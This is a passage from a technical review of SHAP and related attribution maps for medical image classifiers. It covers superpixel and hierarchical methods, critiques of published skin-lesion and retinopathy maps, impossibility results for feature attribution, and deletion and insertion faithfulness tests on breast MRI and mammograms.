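ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps Owen values but replaces the rectangles with regions that follow colours and edges. It builds its tree from the bottom up. Starting with single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

where all three quantities describe the merged region. Uniform, compact areas merge early, and areas separated by a sharp edge merge late. The software then splits the tree from the top, as the partition explainer does. Because the tree comes from the image, two patients' images have different trees, which can divide the same joint effect differently.

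In seven experiments with photographs, faces and pictures of damaged hazelnuts, ShapBPT generally outlined objects better than rectangular trees did with the same budget. One experiment used an artificial model whose output was the visible share of the object's pixels. Pixels have no joint effects in that model, so every tree would give the same values if fully split, and ShapBPT's advantage there comes entirely from reaching the object's outline sooner.

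It is less clear whether a tree that follows edges also suits tissue. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared both kinds of tree on TissueMNIST. The tree that uses rectangles had the better insertion score, and the deletion scores were almost equal.

### Scores on TissueMNIST

Prabhakaran and colleagues used 5,000 test images from TissueMNIST. The table shows averages over the three networks. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

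| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 0.820 | 0.144 |
| Owen values, rectangular tree | 0.552 | 0.143 |
| Owen values, ShapBPT's tree | 0.452 | 0.139 |
| Kernel SHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.445 | 0.157 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.460 | 0.174 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.215 | 0.170 |

MorphoSHAP had the highest insertion score for each network (0.873 with ResNet-50, 0.807 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.778 with ViT-B/16). Its deletion score was only average among the Shapley-based methods.

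The insertion scores are hard to compare because the methods add regions of different sizes. MorphoSHAP's first shape might cover half the image, while each superpixel in a method with 50 of them covers about a fiftieth. The probability would then rise sooner for MorphoSHAP even if both methods ranked the tissue equally well. Adding MorphoSHAP's shapes in random order would show how much of its score comes from their size, but the comparison doesn't include this test. A random order can score highly, as it did on the bone radiographs.

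### Running time and human preference

On ImageNet photographs, MorphoSHAP averaged 0.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.29 for ShapBPT, 0.82 for Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels and 0.02 for Grad-CAM. MorphoSHAP and the superpixel method both use Kernel SHAP with the same maximum number of samples, so MorphoSHAP is most likely faster than the superpixel method because it has fewer players. Eight shapes, for example, give only 256 combinations to run. Keeping more of the overlapping shapes improved the insertion and deletion scores but took longer.

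Prabhakaran and colleagues also recruited 43 people for a study with 150 ImageNet photographs. In the first task, participants guessed the object in a photograph after seeing only the part that a method had marked as most important. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with the partition explainer. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

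In the second task, participants chose the heat map they found clearest and most accurate, picking MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT's in 24.6% and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. Rashid and colleagues had run a similar study with 20 graduate students, who ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and Grad-CAM in 33%. In both studies, participants most often preferred the method developed by the team running the study. People evidently like maps with crisp outlines, but participants could not know what the network had used, and neither study showed pathologists images of tissue.

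### Slides with a billion pixels

Pathologists' slides are far larger than any image discussed so far. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) used lymph-node slides of up to 110,848 pixels per side. Dividing the longest side into 16 equal parts gives regions 6,928 pixels wide, which could hide a small tumour. Patches 224 pixels wide would be small enough, but a square slide with 110,848 pixels per side would contain about 245,000 of them.

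WaFR starts with 16 large regions of the slide and replaces each in turn with a coarse, blocky version of itself. It divides the regions whose replacement lowers the tumour logit most into quadrants and repeats the process, down to single patches. A regression on 127 random masks then ranks the rest of the slide. WaFR needed a median of 176 runs of the classifier. Its final map is a ranking, so the values don't add up to the logit.

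Danese and colleagues tested whether each method ranked patches inside the annotated tumours above the other patches. WaFR had an area under the curve of 0.949, h-Shap 0.922, Kernel SHAP 0.778 and the partition explainer 0.736. The difference between WaFR and h-Shap was not statistically significant. On smaller crops from the slides, with another classifier, h-Shap scored 0.560 and the partition explainer 0.697, so h-Shap's success on whole slides doesn't extend to every tissue classifier. The test measures how well each method agrees with the tumour annotations, not with the classifier.

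WaFR removes one region at a time from an otherwise complete slide. Danese and colleagues warn that this method can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose a slide has two tumour deposits, and either one is enough to raise the log-odds from −4 to 4. Removing one deposit leaves the log-odds at 4 because the other remains, so WaFR may miss both. A Shapley game with the two deposits as players would assign +4 to each.

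## Skin and retinal images: what published SHAP maps are said to prove

Two papers from 2026, one on skin lesions and one on retinal damage, introduce new classifiers and use SHAP maps to argue that these rely on signs of disease. Neither paper tests its maps, so both conclusions depend on how much the red areas in a few photographs can prove.

### Two classifiers and their maps

Sravani and Koppu (2026), in *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion*, classify magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven types, including melanoma. They trained three vision transformers on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 such photographs. Each transformer outputs seven probabilities, and a small fourth network combines all 21 into a diagnosis. The ensemble was correct for 98.4% of 1,103 validation images, and for 96.1% on average when they repeated the training on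 three other splits of the data. They report that the red areas in their SHAP maps follow the lesions, and take this to confirm that the predictions rest on "diagnostically meaningful image regions rather than spurious background features".

In *Dual-SwinOrd*, Yu, Si and Zhong (2026) grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Their network is a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. It has two heads, or sets of final layers. One outputs a logit for each grade and supplies the prediction. The other predicts whether the grade is above a given threshold, such as 1, and serves mainly to improve training. The network was 88.0% accurate on the APTOS 2019 photographs and 86.5% accurate on DDR, a larger Chinese collection. In the SHAP maps, Yu and colleagues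 found red on haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellowish deposits from leaking vessels) and cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches). They call this "strong evidence that our network bases its conclusions on true clinical indicators" and not on artefacts or lighting.

| | Skin lesions | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | SHAP's GradientExplainer | Not stated |
| Explained output | Predicted class; logit or probability not stated | Predicted grade; head and scale not stated |
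| Reference images | 50 validation images from all seven classes | Not stated |
| Samples per map | Not stated | Not stated |
| Maps shown | Examples from every class; number not stated | Examples from both collections; number not stated |
| Sum of attributions checked against the output | No | No |
| Images edited to test the maps | No | No |

The explainer used for Dual-SwinOrd is unnamed, which matters because Deep SHAP, unlike expected gradients, is a poor choice for a transformer. The photograph also affects the prediction through a separate model, PubMedCLIP, which compares the photograph with phrases such as "fundus image with microaneurysms". The result strengthens some channels of the transformer's features more than others. If the software did not follow gradients through PubMedCLIP, the maps omit the photograph's contribution through that model.

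### Formulas and labels in the skin-lesion paper

The formula that Sravani and Koppu give for expected gradients takes gradients only at the patient's image, not at blends of that image with a reference. Under this formula, the 50 references would affect the attributions only through their average, and the attributions would not generally add up to the difference in output. The SHAP library's code uses blends, so this may be an error in the article that did not affect the maps.

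The next formula averages the absolute attributions of the three colour channels. A pixel with attributions of +0.06, −0.03 and −0.03 would score 0.04, even though they sum to zero. No score could be negative, yet Sravani and Koppu describe blue areas as evidence against the predicted class, so either the formula or this reading of the colours must be wrong. They then smooth each map with an 11 × 11 pixel filter, divide it by its own 99th percentile and cut off the extremes, so a reader can't recover the original attributions from the figure.

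A more serious problem is that the paper has almost certainly swapped the names of its two classes, melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). It reports 883 melanomas and 46 nevi in the validation set. HAM10000 contains only 1,113 melanomas and 6,705 nevi, and the validation set was a fifth of the eligible images, chosen to preserve the class proportions, so it should contain at most about 223 melanomas. If the names were swapped, the network found 96% of melanomas rather than 99%, and only 86% of the lesions it called melanoma were melanomas, rather than 99.5%.

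The label swap may extend to the figures. Sravani and Koppu write that the maps for melanoma match its asymmetric border and varied colour, and that the maps for nevi are symmetric, as expected for a benign lesion. If the labels in the figures are also swapped, these descriptions were matched to the wrong diagnoses without anyone noticing. Interpreting a map by eye is a weak test when people can find a plausible clinical explanation for almost any pattern.

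### From a red exudate to a clinical reason

Yu and colleagues describe the agreement between red areas and lesions as complete, but report no measure of it, such as the share of positive attribution that falls inside lesions outlined by an ophthalmologist. Even if the agreement is complete and the explainer worked properly, reaching their conclusion takes several more steps.

The colours depend on the reference images, which the paper does not identify. In a map for "moderate", an exudate that is red when the reference images show healthy retinas may be colourless when they show severely diseased ones, and the clear areas around it may be red instead.

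The colour also doesn't show which property of the exudate mattered. Exudates are bright, yellow and sharply outlined. If a network responded to any small bright spot, its SHAP maps would colour exudates red in every eye that has them, just as they would for a network that recognises exudates. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would need photographs with other kinds of bright spots, such as reflections.

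A network can rely on the background even when the SHAP map shows it as pale. Suppose the overall lighting of a 224 × 224 photograph adds 3 to the log-odds, spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, while an exudate of 200 pixels adds 2. Each exudate pixel receives 0.01 from the exudate, but each pixel in the photograph receives only about 0.00006 from the lighting. On a normal colour scale, the exudate would be deep red and the background white, even though the lighting contributes more to the prediction. Yu and colleagues include lighting among the artefacts they consider excluded, and they note that it varies in APTOS, whose photographs come from several kinds of camera.

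Finally, removing a lesion shown in red on the map need not lower the score. This can happen with graded diseases, because additional lesions favour "moderate" over "mild" but also "severe" over "moderate". Suppose the log-odds of "moderate" are −4 with no haemorrhage, 2 with either of two haemorrhages and 1 with both. Each haemorrhage contributes +6 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of +2.5. Both are red on the map, but erasing one would raise the log-odds from 1 to 2.

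The maps make it less likely that Dual-SwinOrd ignores lesions altogether, but they can't distinguish a network that relies on lesions from one that relies on lesions a little and on lighting a lot. Telling the two apart would require editing the images, for example by replacing exudates with healthy retina, or by changing the lighting and leaving the lesions alone. Similar edits confirmed the role of text markers on COVID-19 radiographs.

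### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the gap between attributions and the effects of edits is a general one. One of their motivating questions is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. They consider methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if it always satisfies local accuracy.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

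SHAP, integrated gradients and expected gradients all have both properties. The theorem concerns what a user can learn from an attribution about how the model behaves when one feature changes by a limited amount and the others stay fixed.

Three invented classifiers illustrate the difficulty. Each computes the log-odds of a disease from the brightness of one image patch. The reference patch is black, and the patient's patch has a brightness of 0.6.

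| Classifier | Log-odds at 0 (reference) | At 0.5 | At 0.6 (patient) | At 0.7 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Falling near the patient | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +3 |
| Flat near the patient | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 |

Darkening the patch slightly would lower the log-odds of the first classifier, raise those of the second and leave those of the third unchanged. The attribution is +3 in every case because it depends only on the outputs for the patient and the reference.

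The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some reference values must lie outside the range of changes in question. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

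Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can choose any behaviour near the patient's image and any number, and some model will have that behaviour and receive that number as its attribution. It follows that no rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest rate of correct answers for models that have the behaviour in question, and specificity is its lowest rate for models that don't. A coin toss has 0.5 for both. The result extends to groups of features, such as all the pixels of a lesion.

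Even the sign of an attribution can be misleading. Take the model f(x) = 2x² − x at x = 1, with two equally common reference values, √0.75 and −√0.75. The output is 1 and the average output for the references is 1.5, so any complete method must give x an attribution of −0.5, the difference between the two. But the slope at x = 1 is +3, so a small increase in x raises the output. If we replace the 2 with a random number from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in 31% of the models.

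SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what SHAP values can reveal. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten CNNs on each of three collections of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their brightness range. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME all predicted the effects hardly better than chance. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. The image results are limited evidence about medical maps, because doctors look at lesions rather than single pixels, and one pixel rarely has much effect on a CNN.

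### Narrowing the question or the model

The three classifiers do agree on one edit, replacing the patch with black, which lowers the log-odds by 3 in each of them, exactly as the attribution indicates. With several features, the attribution is the average of such changes over different orders of replacement. A SHAP value therefore measures the effect of replacing features with the reference, and the theorem concerns users who want to know something else.

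For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. They give a guarantee for models whose output can't change faster than their input. By their formula, five runs at random values have a 92% chance of detecting that a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can alter the output by 0.01. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same kind of guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the pixels can change in so many combinations. Specific questions take far fewer runs, and a single run is enough to find out how the output changes when healthy retina replaces one particular exudate.

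Another reply is to restrict the models instead of the question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how these models could classify a random sample of other cases. By this standard, SHAP values are informative if the model is known to be a decision tree with few levels. If it could be any decision tree, they are uninformative for any finite number of explained cases.

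The same idea applies to the three classifiers in the table. If the user knew that the log-odds rise in a nearly straight line between reference and patient, only the first classifier would remain possible, and the user could infer the effect of a small change from an attribution of +3. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing such information about a model's stability with its explanations. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave image classifiers to future work. A transformer with tens of millions of weights is closer to an unrestricted tree than to one with few levels.

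### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a different objection, first made in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features that played no part in a prediction above features that did. Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any member is removed.

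*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. In the case being explained, all four features are absent, so the output is 0. The absence of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees this output whether or not feature 1 is present, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is +0.172, larger in magnitude than the −0.120 that each of the three relevant features receives.

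Feature 1 gets credit because learning its value can change the average output while other features are still unknown. When no features are known, the average output over all 16 combinations is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is absent doubles the average to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when feature 1 is absent. Feature 1 makes no difference once the other three features are known to be absent, but the Shapley value averages its effect over every order in which the features can be revealed.

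To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and the problem affected only 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in 0.16% of pairs. These percentages give every function equal weight, so they don't predict how often the problem occurs in trained networks. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for larger numbers of features too.

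Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. Their arithmetic is correct, but their conclusion depends on defining importance as sufficiency. The Shapley value measures how much each feature moves the average output between the base value and the prediction, and in the example feature 1 does move it. The objection does refute anyone who takes a large attribution as proof that the prediction depended on that feature in this patient, which is roughly how Yu and colleagues read their maps.

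### Changing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva have since kept the Shapley formula and looked for a better value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several that correct some or all of the problems. One of them, also described in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), sets the payoff of a set of features to the probability that the predicted class stays the same when the other features vary. This doesn't help in the four-feature example, because with only classes 0 and 1 the new payoff is 1 minus the old one. All the Shapley values change sign, and feature 1 still has the largest in magnitude.

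*The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a stricter rule, in which a set of features has a payoff of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Features 2, 3 and 4 then receive one third each, and feature 1 receives nothing. Irrelevant features always receive zero under this rule, because adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

The sufficiency rule also works for models that output a score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that always outputs 1 if feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the model outputs 1.5 with feature 2 and −0.5 without it. When both features are present, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet its ordinary SHAP value is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25. Learning that feature 1 is present raises the average output by 0.25 if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by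 0.25 if feature 2 is known to be present, so the two effects cancel. The sufficiency rule assigns 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

The new rule has considerable drawbacks for medical images. The attributions add up to 1 instead of the change in log-odds, and none of them can be negative, so the map can't show evidence against a diagnosis. Sufficiency is also very hard to satisfy in a photograph. An exudate doesn't guarantee the grade "moderate" if the rest of the retina could contain anything, including signs of severe disease. The smallest sufficient sets might cover most of the image, and finding them would require showing that nothing in the remaining pixels could change the grade.

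### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, based on the choices that determine an attribution. For a SHAP map of a diagnostic image, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Output:** the class or grade, the head that produces it, and whether the attributions are in probabilities, logits or log-odds.
- **Method:** the explainer, its software version, the number of samples, and any part of the network that the calculation leaves out.
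- **Reference:** which images the authors used, how many, how they chose them, and the base value.
- **Total:** the model's output for the image and the sum of the attributions, which together with the base value show whether local accuracy holds.
- **Display:** how the authors combined colour channels, whether they smoothed or clipped the map, and a colour scale with numbers.
- **Selection:** how many maps the authors computed, how they chose the ones in the figure, and whether these include wrong predictions.
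- **Regions:** the total attribution inside and outside the lesions over the whole test set, which would reveal a weak effect spread across the background.

Most of this fits in a caption. For a retinal photograph, an invented caption might read: "Log-odds of moderate retinopathy against all other grades: 2.1. Base value: −1.4, from 100 randomly chosen healthy retinas. Expected gradients, 2,000 draws. Sum of attributions: 3.4, of which 1.9 lies within outlined lesions." The sum is close to 3.5, the difference between the output and the base value, so the estimate passes the basic check. The reader also learns that 1.5 of the 3.4 lies outside the lesions, even if that part of the map looks white.

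Authors who claim that a network uses a clinical sign should report an experiment that could have proved them wrong. For Dual-SwinOrd, they could replace the exudates in a few hundred photographs with healthy retina, replace equally large areas elsewhere as a control, and publish the change in log-odds for both.

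## Breast imaging: testing whether a map marks what the model uses

Replacing an exudate with healthy retina tests one claim about one classifier. To check whether a mapping method is faithful more generally, researchers can run automated tests on thousands of maps. Two 2026 studies did this for breast images, one with MRI scans and one with mammograms. Neither included SHAP, but the tests can be applied to any map, and some of the results carry over to SHAP because it shares part of its calculation with the methods studied.

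### Random weights and shuffled labels

One kind of test changes the network while keeping the image the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and drew a new map at each stage. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

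Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a classifier.

In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the pixel attributions were scrambled. The signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looks only at the shape of the coloured area could mistake the map of an untrained network for that of a trained one.

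Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the surviving outline to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel and its reference. This factor doesn't depend on the weights, and with a black reference it is the image itself. When they removed the factor, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomization fell by about half.

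Deep SHAP and expected gradients multiply by the same factor, so their maps can also keep the outline of the image when the weights are random. Versions of both without the factor responded to randomization, but their values no longer add up to the change in output. Exact Shapley values computed against a single reference image share part of the problem, because a pixel that matches the reference gets zero in any network.

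Passing the test is weak evidence that a map marks what the model uses, since a method can pass by replacing one wrong map with another. Teneggi and colleagues found that h-Shap and every method they compared it with passed on synthetic images. The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

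### A deletion curve with four regions

Deletion tests remove parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes. In a hypothetical example, a mammogram is divided into four quarters and the model's log-odds of cancer are 2. Removing the quarter with a mass lowers the log-odds by 3, removing the quarter with dense tissue lowers them by 1, and removing either of the others has no effect. A correct map ranks the quarter with the mass first and the one with dense tissue second.

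| Quarters removed | Probability, most important first | Probability, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve for the middle column. With straight lines between the points and a horizontal axis of total length 1, the score is 0.25. Lower is better. A map that ranked the dense tissue ahead of the mass would score 0.37, and a random order would average 0.50. An insertion test starts with all four quarters removed and restores the most important first. This produces the same images as the right-hand column in reverse order, so the insertion score is 0.75.

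The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing quarters. Suppose the software fills them with black, the network's training images contained no black squares, and its log-odds output falls by a further 3 whenever an image contains at least one. The correct map now scores 0.12, the map with the dense tissue first scores 0.14, and a random order scores 0.19. All three scores look excellent, and the difference between the correct map and a random one has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.07.

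Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested a fixed set of methods on photographs with 40 combinations of network, fill and region size. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. A researcher could therefore choose a setting in which a favoured method ranks first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this kind of manipulation on several datasets.

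As a remedy, Blücher and colleagues subtract the area for the most-important-first order from the area for the least-important-first order to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). A random order has an SRG of zero on average with any fill. Using the SRG reduced the number of rankings to seven, which disagreed only about neighbouring, low-ranked methods. In the example with four quarters, the correct map has an SRG of 0.50, but black squares would reduce it to 0.16, so scores from different fills aren't always comparable.

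The paper also tested Shapley values directly, with 25 superpixels per photograph and a 50-layer CNN. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, depending on the fill used to compute them. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, removing one superpixel at a time scored 0.33, and integrated gradients with a zero reference scored 0.23. Shapley values did best when computed with the same fill as the test, but they came first even with the least favourable fill. This is good evidence for sampled Shapley values of large regions. It doesn't cover expected gradients, which are calculated more like integrated gradients, the lowest-scoring of these methods.

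A deletion curve can also fall steeply when the map misses much of the evidence the model uses. In a test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), deleting the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the network's output fastest at first, but then the decline stalled. The review connects this pattern to adversarial examples, in which small, well-chosen changes disrupt a network without removing much of the evidence.

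### Retraining and filling from neighbours

A network may respond badly to altered images because it never saw any in training. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deals with this by removing the most important pixels from all the images and training a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels carried information about the class.

But the maps explain the original network, not the new one. If a classifier relies on a text marker and an accurate map leads to the marker's removal, the new network can learn to use the lungs instead. Its accuracy would then stay high, and the map would get a bad score despite being accurate.

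The shape or position of the removed area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object for removal, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. They also trained a network on only the shapes of the holes in small photographs from ten classes. With holes based on one version of integrated gradients, this network was right almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the complete photographs. On mammograms, a retrained network could learn that a hole the shape of a mass means cancer.

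Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

If the direct neighbours have a total brightness of 2.8 and the diagonal ones 2.0, the pixel becomes 0.467 + 0.167 ≈ 0.63. When neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the smooth fill.

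The rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important pixels first had a correlation of about zero with a fixed fill and about 0.6 with ROAD's fill. Rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

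These results come from photographs, and filling from neighbours can fail on breast images. If a map marks only the centre of a white mass, the neighbouring pixels are also white, so the fill restores most of the mass. The output may then hardly change, even if the classifier relies on the marked pixels.

### Breast MRI: four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much the method of removal matters on medical images. They trained a vision transformer on MRI scans of single breasts to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion. It processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices with a second transformer. They tested seven kinds of map on 116 scans:

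- Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which combine the network's internal activations with gradients.
- Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR, which combine attention weights with gradients.
- Last-layer attention and attention rollout, which use attention weights alone.

They removed patches in four ways: filling them with a value far below any in the scans ("black"), filling them with a value far above any in the scans ("white"), filling them with the scan's own lowest value, or masking them in the attention calculation. The table gives deletion scores for four of the maps; lower is better.

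| Map | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

Gradient attention rollout came first with black patches, Grad-CAM came first with white patches and with the scan's lowest value, and the two tied with attention masking. The differences between them are much smaller than the confidence intervals, so the test doesn't show which is better. The best map's lead over a random order varied far more. It was only 0.009 with black patches but 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than a random order with black patches.

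The black scores are probably weak evidence about the maps. They average the network's confidence over the three classes, and a network that gave the same three probabilities for every image would score one third. All the black scores lie between 0.346 and 0.358, which suggests that after a few patches were blacked out, the network's output barely depended on the rest of the scan.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it adds no artificial brightness values. But predictions from partial images can still be unreliable if the network wasn't trained on them, as Covert and colleagues found. Poolpol and colleagues also report two different deletion scores for the same version of GMAR with the same masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

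The ranking of methods also depended on the score. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout, but gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions. Maps based on attention alone, which are the same for every diagnosis, had deletion scores of 0.407 and 0.413, well behind the leaders. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its lead came from explaining a particular class. SHAP maps also explain a particular output, so a fair comparison would group them with the class-specific methods.

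The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for faithfulness, because a map should reflect even a poor model. But the ranking could be different for a better model.

### Eleven methods on three networks

A broader 2026 benchmark by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, also found that no method was always best. It compared eleven methods on everyday photographs and ten collections of small medical images. The models were a CNN (ResNet-50), a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text. The study averaged each method's ranks on six scores, including insertion, deletion and stability under small changes to the image.

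SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, and occlusion, which covers one window of the image at a time, ranked first on CLIP. SHAP was not among the eleven methods tested. The most similar method tested, integrated gradients with a black reference, ranked eighth on ResNet-50, ninth on ViT-Base and fifth on CLIP. Expected gradients, which uses real images as references, could rank higher or lower, and the benchmark included no method close to Kernel SHAP.

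The rankings should be treated with caution. Two of the six scores measure how well a blurred image recovers as the marked regions return. They have identical values in table after table, although one should record the network's confidence and the other its accuracy, so the average rank counts one result twice. For ResNet-50 on ultrasound, plain gradients rank first in the article but occlusion ranks first in the supplement, although there is only one ultrasound collection, of breast scans.

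The breast ultrasound scores also show why one curve isn't enough. In the supplementary tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has the best (lowest) deletion score of any method, 0.411, but the worst insertion score, 0.474. Most of the other methods score above 0.7 on both. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as in SRG, gives 0.06 for Grad-CAM and between −0.13 and +0.09 for the others. If both tests used the same fill, no method did much better by this measure than a random order would.

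### Mammograms: testing the map and the classifier separately

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white glandular tissue can hide a white tumour. The audit used 1,345 film mammograms with cancer from 751 patients. Jaheen trained three CNN designs five times each, on different sets of patients, so that every mammogram could be tested with classifiers that had not been trained on that patient's images. The 15 classifiers each had a single malignancy logit, and their average area under the curve was 0.79. The maps came from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients with a black reference, and occlusion with a blurred window. Jaheen scored only the maps' positive values.

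To test faithfulness, Jaheen used ROAD to replace between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast, so the replaced area ranged from slightly less than a typical lesion to about 15 times its size. The score, SRG, is the drop in the temperature-scaled logit when the most salient pixels are replaced, minus the drop when the least salient are replaced. For example, if replacing the most salient 5% lowers the logit from 1.5 to 0.3, and replacing the least salient 5% lowers it from 1.5 to 1.4, the score for that fraction is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Jaheen averaged the score over five fractions.

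It was above zero for 94% to 99% of the mammograms, so the maps nearly always ranked pixels better than chance. This is a modest standard, because the least salient pixels may be plain fat that no classifier would use, and a map that only marked bright spots might also meet it.

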